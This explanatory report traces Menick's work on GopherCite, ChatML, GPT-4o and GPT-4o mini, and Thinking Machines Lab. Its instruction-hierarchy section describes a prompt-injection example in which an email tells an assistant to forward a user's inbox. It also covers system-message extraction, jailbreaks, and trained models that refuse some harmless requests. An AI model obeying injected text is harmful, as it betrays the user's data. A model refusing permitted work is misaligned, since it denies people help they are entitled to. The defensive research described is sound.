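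Whether the threshold is worthwhile depends on how harmful a bad answer is. If GopherCite had to answer 100 questions from NaturalQuestions, it would give about 80 good answers and 20 bad ones. With the threshold it gives roughly 63 good answers and 7 bad ones, so it avoids 13 bad answers and loses 17 good ones. The tradeoff is better on ELI5, where it avoids about 19 bad answers and loses 11 good ones. Menick and colleagues point out that the 90% exceeds the human score on NaturalQuestions, but the human answers had to cover every question. They did not run a test in which people may also abstain, leaving that for later work.

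### Supported but false

TruthfulQA is a set of questions designed to draw out common misconceptions and fictions. When asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, GopherCite answered "wings" and quoted a page with the company's slogan. Raters marked this answer as plausible and supported but untrue. When asked what firemen do to houses that contain controversial books, GopherCite answered that they burn them and quoted a description of the novel *Fahrenheit 451*.

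Across the whole TruthfulQA set, raters found 59.3% of GopherCite's answers plausible and supported, but only 22.4% truthful. Plain Gopher, which gave no quotes, scored higher for truthfulness, at 31.0%, because it avoided many more questions and TruthfulQA counts a refusal to answer as truthful. The share of answers that were both truthful and informative was almost the same, at 21.2% for Gopher and 22.2% for GopherCite.

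Better instructions might fix part of this, since raters' comments suggest they knew the claims were not literally true. Menick and colleagues also describe a deeper problem. Hardly anyone writes down something as obvious as the fact that Red Bull does not make people grow wings, so a model that must quote a source has nothing to quote for the true answer. GopherCite did better on the myth that people use only 10% of their brains, because there are articles that debunk it.

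The paper lists further limits:

- Web pages can be wrong, and so can Wikipedia. No list of approved sources would cover every claim of interest.
- One quote is often not enough. A study can look convincing to a reader who does not know that several others failed to replicate it.
- A quote can present one side of a contested question as settled.
- Some true claims have no short quote behind them. To support "No US President was ever an AI researcher", a model would have to go through the occupations of all the presidents.

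### What the quotes were for

The announcement concludes that citing evidence is "only one part of an overall strategy for safety and trustworthiness". It proposes that future models hold a dialogue with the user, for instance to ask whether they want the literal truth about Red Bull or what is true in the world of its advertisements. The paper adds that future work has to deal with the trustworthiness of sources, and it mainly suggests debate for this and several other problems.

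In debate, which Irving and others proposed in 2018, two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question and a person judges. With quotes, a second model would search for passages that count against the first model's answer, which would expose cherry-picking. Debate would also help with the claim about presidents, which would stand if the second model could not find a counterexample. Menick and colleagues concede that debate would not settle statistical claims, such as how many Wikipedia articles about plants contain the word "foam". They had not tested any of these remedies.

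Irving told Filan that GopherCite was a building block for debate from the start. An argument has to end in facts that the judge can check, and quotes from documents extend these beyond what everyone already knows. Quotes also make ratings more useful, because a rater who doesn't know how long George Washington lived can still judge whether a passage supports the answer. Irving accepted the risk that such work can also make AI more capable. These are Irving's views. The paper and the announcement also express support for debate and dialogue, but Menick is one of eleven people named on them, so that support is at best indirect evidence of what Menick personally thought.

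### Other systems that cite sources

Two similar systems appeared while the team was working on GopherCite. Google's *LaMDA* (2022) is a conversational model that can consult outside sources such as a search engine. Its paper reports that larger models were better at making claims a reader can check against a known source, though still far worse than people, and that access to outside sources helped significantly. LaMDA gives the user a web address, whereas GopherCite gives the relevant passage. OpenAI's *WebGPT* (2021) is closer to GopherCite because it provides quotes and learns from human preferences. According to Menick and colleagues, WebGPT differs in that it writes its own search queries, can search several times for one question, and can combine several supported claims in an answer. It also learned from human demonstrations, which GopherCite did not use. The two teams used different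 questions and raters, so their scores do not show which system was better.

The projects were connected through people who had worked on debate. *WebGPT* thanks Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano in its acknowledgements for suggesting the project, and Dario Amodei for suggesting work on factual errors. Christiano and Amodei had co-written the debate proposal with Irving, and Barnes had worked on debate experiments at OpenAI.

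*Verifiable by Design* (2024), which appeared at the language-processing conference NAACL in 2025, describes a later method that doesn't use a search engine. Language models memorise much of the text they read in pretraining, and the method, Quote-Tuning, trains them to quote it. A model writes several responses to the same prompt, and a computer ranks them by how much of their wording comes directly from a trusted collection such as Wikipedia. Quote-Tuning then trains the model to prefer the responses that quote more. It needs no human ratings, which took much of the effort on GopherCite. Restricting quotes to a trusted collection also excludes some of the unreliable pages that GopherCite accepted. But the ranking measures copying, not whether a passage is true or supports a conclusion, and Red Bull's slogan would still be an exact quote. A model that quotes from memory also cannot cite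 anything newer than its training data, whereas GopherCite could look up the results of the latest Winter Olympics.

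## What has Menick done at OpenAI and since?

OpenAI credits Menick as one of many people who worked on post-training data for GPT-4 (2023), and as a lead on GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini (both 2024).

### Data and a message format for GPT-4

OpenAI's credits for GPT-4 put Menick in three groups under the heading "Reinforcement Learning and Alignment", which covers most of the model's post-training:

- Dataset contributions (39 people). These are typically example answers and human comparisons.
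- Data infrastructure (25 people). This is the software that collects such material, stores it and feeds it to training runs.
- ChatML format (11 people). ChatML, short for Chat Markup Language, is the layout in which a chat model receives a conversation.

The names are in alphabetical order, so Menick's position in each group has no significance. Menick is not on the separate list of core contributors to this part of GPT-4. The first two jobs resemble the work on GopherCite, whose team had to collect tens of thousands of human judgements.

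ChatML labels each message in a model's input with its author's role. A pretrained model reads one continuous stream of text, so if a developer's instructions and a user's question simply follow one another, the model has to infer who wrote what. According to OpenAI's *Introducing APIs for GPT‑3.5 Turbo and Whisper*, earlier GPT models took in unstructured text, while the ChatGPT models take a sequence of messages with information attached to each. A ChatML message starts with a special marker, followed by the author's role (system, user or assistant), the text and a closing marker.

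According to Microsoft's *Chat Markup Language ChatML (Preview)*, a conversation starts with a system message that prepares the model for its task. For a bookshop's chatbot, that message might be an instruction to discuss only books. The user message holds the customer's question. The software then opens an assistant message, which the model completes autoregressively, as usual, until it predicts the closing marker. The markers are special tokens, so users can't forge a system message by typing one if the software handles their text properly.

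Luke Metz led the work on the format, and the credits don't specify what each of the others did. Six of the eleven people in the ChatML group are also credited on the programming interface (API) that brought the format to outside developers in March 2023. Menick is not, so he probably worked on the format for training more than on its public launch. Similar formats are still used elsewhere. *Chat Template*, documentation from the model developer Liquid AI, described one in May 2026.

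### A pretraining lead for GPT-4o

OpenAI released GPT-4o, a model that handles text, images and sound, in May 2024. The language section of its credits lists Aidan Clark, Alex Paino and Menick as pretraining leads, again in alphabetical order, this time by first name.

The title covers less than it suggests, because OpenAI credited other people with leading much of the work that goes into pretraining. Clemens Winter and Lia Guy led the work on architecture, Sam Schoenholz and Daniel Levy led optimisation, and a group of four, including Paino, led pretraining data. Audio pretraining had its own leads, and Nick Ryder led the pretraining organisation. OpenAI does not define what was left for the three pretraining leads to do. People in such a role usually combine these parts into one training run, choose between competing uses of the available computing power, and deal with problems during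 the run. Menick had some experience of large training runs from Gopher.

### GPT-4o mini

OpenAI released GPT-4o mini, a smaller and much cheaper model, on 18 July 2024. The acknowledgements in *GPT‑4o mini* (2024) list eight leads: Menick, Kevin Lu, Shengjia Zhao, Eric Wallace, Hongyu Ren, Haitang Hu, Nick Stathas and Felipe Petroski Such. The list is not alphabetical, so first place may well mean that Menick had the largest role, though OpenAI does not explain the order. The Org also says Menick led the project.

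GPT-4o mini's main attraction was its price of 15 cents per million input tokens and 60 cents per million output tokens. A request with 2,000 input tokens and 500 output tokens cost 0.06 cents. The same request would have cost 0.5 cents at GPT-3.5 Turbo's March 2023 price, about eight times as much. GPT-4o mini could take in 128,000 tokens at once, or about 320 book pages by OpenAI's conversion.

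OpenAI compared it with the small models of two competitors, Google's Gemini Flash and Anthropic's Claude Haiku. The scores are percentages:

| Test | GPT-4o mini | Gemini Flash | Claude Haiku |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) | 82.0 | 77.9 | 73.8 |
| MGSM (school mathematics in several languages) | 87.0 | 75.5 | 71.7 |
| HumanEval (short programming tasks) | 87.2 | 71.5 | 75.9 |
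| MMMU (questions that combine text and images) | 59.4 | 56.1 | 50.2 |

For each competing model, OpenAI used the highest score it could find among the developer's figures, a public leaderboard and its own tests, so the comparison seems fair to the competitors. OpenAI also claimed that people preferred GPT-4o mini to GPT-4 in chat, but according to a footnote, that result came from comparing an earlier version of GPT-4o mini with one particular version of GPT-4 Turbo.

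GPT-4o mini trailed the full GPT-4o by much more in some languages than in others. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-4o mini scored 93.9% on school science questions in English, and GPT-4o scored 94.8%. On the same questions in Yoruba, a West African language, GPT-4o mini scored 43.8% and GPT-4o scored 65.8%. GPT-3.5 Turbo, which GPT-4o mini replaced in ChatGPT, scored 27.3% in Yoruba, barely better than guessing among four options.

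In the announcement, OpenAI did not give the model's size or explain how it got such scores from a cheap model, so there is no way to connect Menick with any particular technical decision.

### The instruction hierarchy

GPT-4o mini was also the first model in OpenAI's API to use the company's instruction hierarchy. ChatML can mark which message came from the developer, but this does not by itself make the model give that message priority. *The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an assistant that opens an email and obeys an order in it to forward the user's entire inbox to a stranger. This kind of attack is called prompt injection.

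Their remedy is to train the model to rank its sources. System messages come first, then the user's messages, and text from outside tools such as web pages comes last. The training data covers two cases:

1. When instructions are compatible, the model should follow all of them. The researchers took requests such as "write a 20 line poem in spanish", split them into parts, and placed the parts at different levels. They trained the model to give the answer it would have given to the whole request.
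2. When a lower-ranked instruction conflicts with a higher one, the researchers trained the model to answer as if it had never seen the lower one, or to refuse if it could not otherwise proceed. They treated every instruction found on a web page as a conflict.

In tests on GPT-3.5 Turbo, the method improved defence against system message extraction by 63%. It also raised resistance to jailbreaks, which try to get around a model's safety training, by over 30%, although the training data contained no jailbreaks. But the model also ignored or refused some harmless requests. The GPT-4o mini announcement includes no such measurements, so these figures cannot be applied to that model.

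Menick is not among the paper's six authors. Eric Wallace, one of its three joint first authors, was also a lead of GPT-4o mini and is the more likely link between the method and the model. Menick's only documented connection is indirect. Menick had worked on a format for GPT-4 that keeps messages apart, and the hierarchy depends on a format of this kind.

Prompt injection remains a problem. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) describes OpenAI's method as the first training-based response. The paper extends the hierarchy to five levels and penalises violations near the top more heavily, on the grounds that a web page overriding a platform's safety rules does more harm than a clash between lower levels.

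### What became of the models

GPT-4o mini lasted less than a year in ChatGPT. BGR's *OpenAI’s GPT-4.1 is available in ChatGPT as of today* (2025) reported in May 2025 that GPT-4.1 mini was replacing it for all users. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o around the release of GPT-5, then restored it after some subscribers asked for more time to move their work to other models. OpenAI removed it again on 13 February 2026, as it had announced two weeks earlier (OpenAI, 2026).

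Developers can still use both models through the API, but OpenAI announced on 14 October 2026 that it will shut down GPT-4o mini and the remaining dated versions of GPT-4o there on 14 January 2027. It recommends GPT-6 Luna as the replacement for both.

### An unconfirmed role in post-training

The Org also credits Menick with managing the post-training of OpenAI's "flagship model", but it does not name the model, and no other source supports the claim. One obvious candidate is GPT-4o, but its credits name Liam Fedus and Luke Metz as post-training leads. The other is GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, the month Menick reportedly left. The long list of contributors in OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑4.5* (2025) does not include Menick. Leaving the company would not by itself explain the omission, because the list includes Mira Murati, Lilian Weng and Andrew Tulloch, who had already left to start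 Thinking Machines Lab.

Menick may still have managed post-training for an update to GPT-4o, such as the version dated 20 November 2024. The profile's statements about GPT-4o pretraining and GPT-4o mini match OpenAI's credits, which makes the claim more credible, but the profile is the only source for this role.

### Thinking Machines Lab

Thinking Machines Lab describes itself as a research and product company that wants to make AI systems easier to understand and customise. It argues that scientific understanding of the most advanced systems lags behind their abilities, that a few top laboratories hold most of the knowledge about training these systems, and that people find it hard to adapt them to their own needs and values. The company gives its mission as "advancing collaborative general intelligence" in a job advertisement, *Research Engineer, Infrastructure, RL Systems*.

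The lab's first product, Tinker, addresses the second and third of these concerns. Contrary Research's *Thinking Machines Lab* explains that Tinker lets developers adapt existing models while the lab handles the difficult parts of training across many chips, such as scheduling the work and recovering from failures.

The Org lists Menick on the lab's "Founding Team", which probably means he was an early employee, not a founder. Lightspeed, one of the lab's investors, names six co-founders on its page *Thinking Machines*: Murati, Weng, Tulloch, Metz, John Schulman and Barret Zoph. Menick had worked with several of them, since Metz, Schulman and Zoph are all in the ChatML group in the GPT-4 credits.

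No known publication or product release from Thinking Machines Lab credits Menick. In June 2026 the lab's research blog, *Connectionism*, listed four posts, all from September and October 2025. Their named authors are Schulman, Jeremy Bernstein, Horace He and Kevin Lu, who was second on the list of GPT-4o mini leads. Three posts also mention collaboration with unnamed others at the lab, so Menick may have contributed to them.

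### Where Menick works now

It is unclear where Menick worked in late 2026. The most recent fairly reliable evidence is a December 2025 profile on The Org, which lists Menick at Thinking Machines Lab. Several colleagues returned to OpenAI the following month, and Menick may have too.

LLMpeople, the automated directory that also mentions a Harvard doctorate, lists Menick at OpenAI in an entry last reviewed in March 2026. The only technical report it connects with Menick is the 2023 GPT-4 report, so the entry is more likely to be out of date than to reflect a return to OpenAI.

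### Personal statements about AI

Searches for Menick's name have found no talk, interview, post or signed letter in which Menick gives a personal view on AI risk, safety or governance. One may still exist, since searches can miss a name on an open letter with thousands of signatures.

Menick's name appears on joint documents, including the GopherCite paper and its announcement, but these express the views of a whole team. OpenAI also credits Menick and dozens of other people with writing the blog post that introduced GPT-4o. The GPT-4o mini announcement expresses a commitment to making AI "as broadly accessible as possible", but it lists OpenAI as its author and Menick only in the acknowledgements.

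LLMpeople describes Menick as working on "reinforcement learning and AI alignment", which may come from the heading in the GPT-4 credits. Under that heading, Menick is credited with work on data and message formatting, and is not listed in the separate groups for model safety and refusals. The description is therefore weak evidence of Menick's opinions on the risks of AI.
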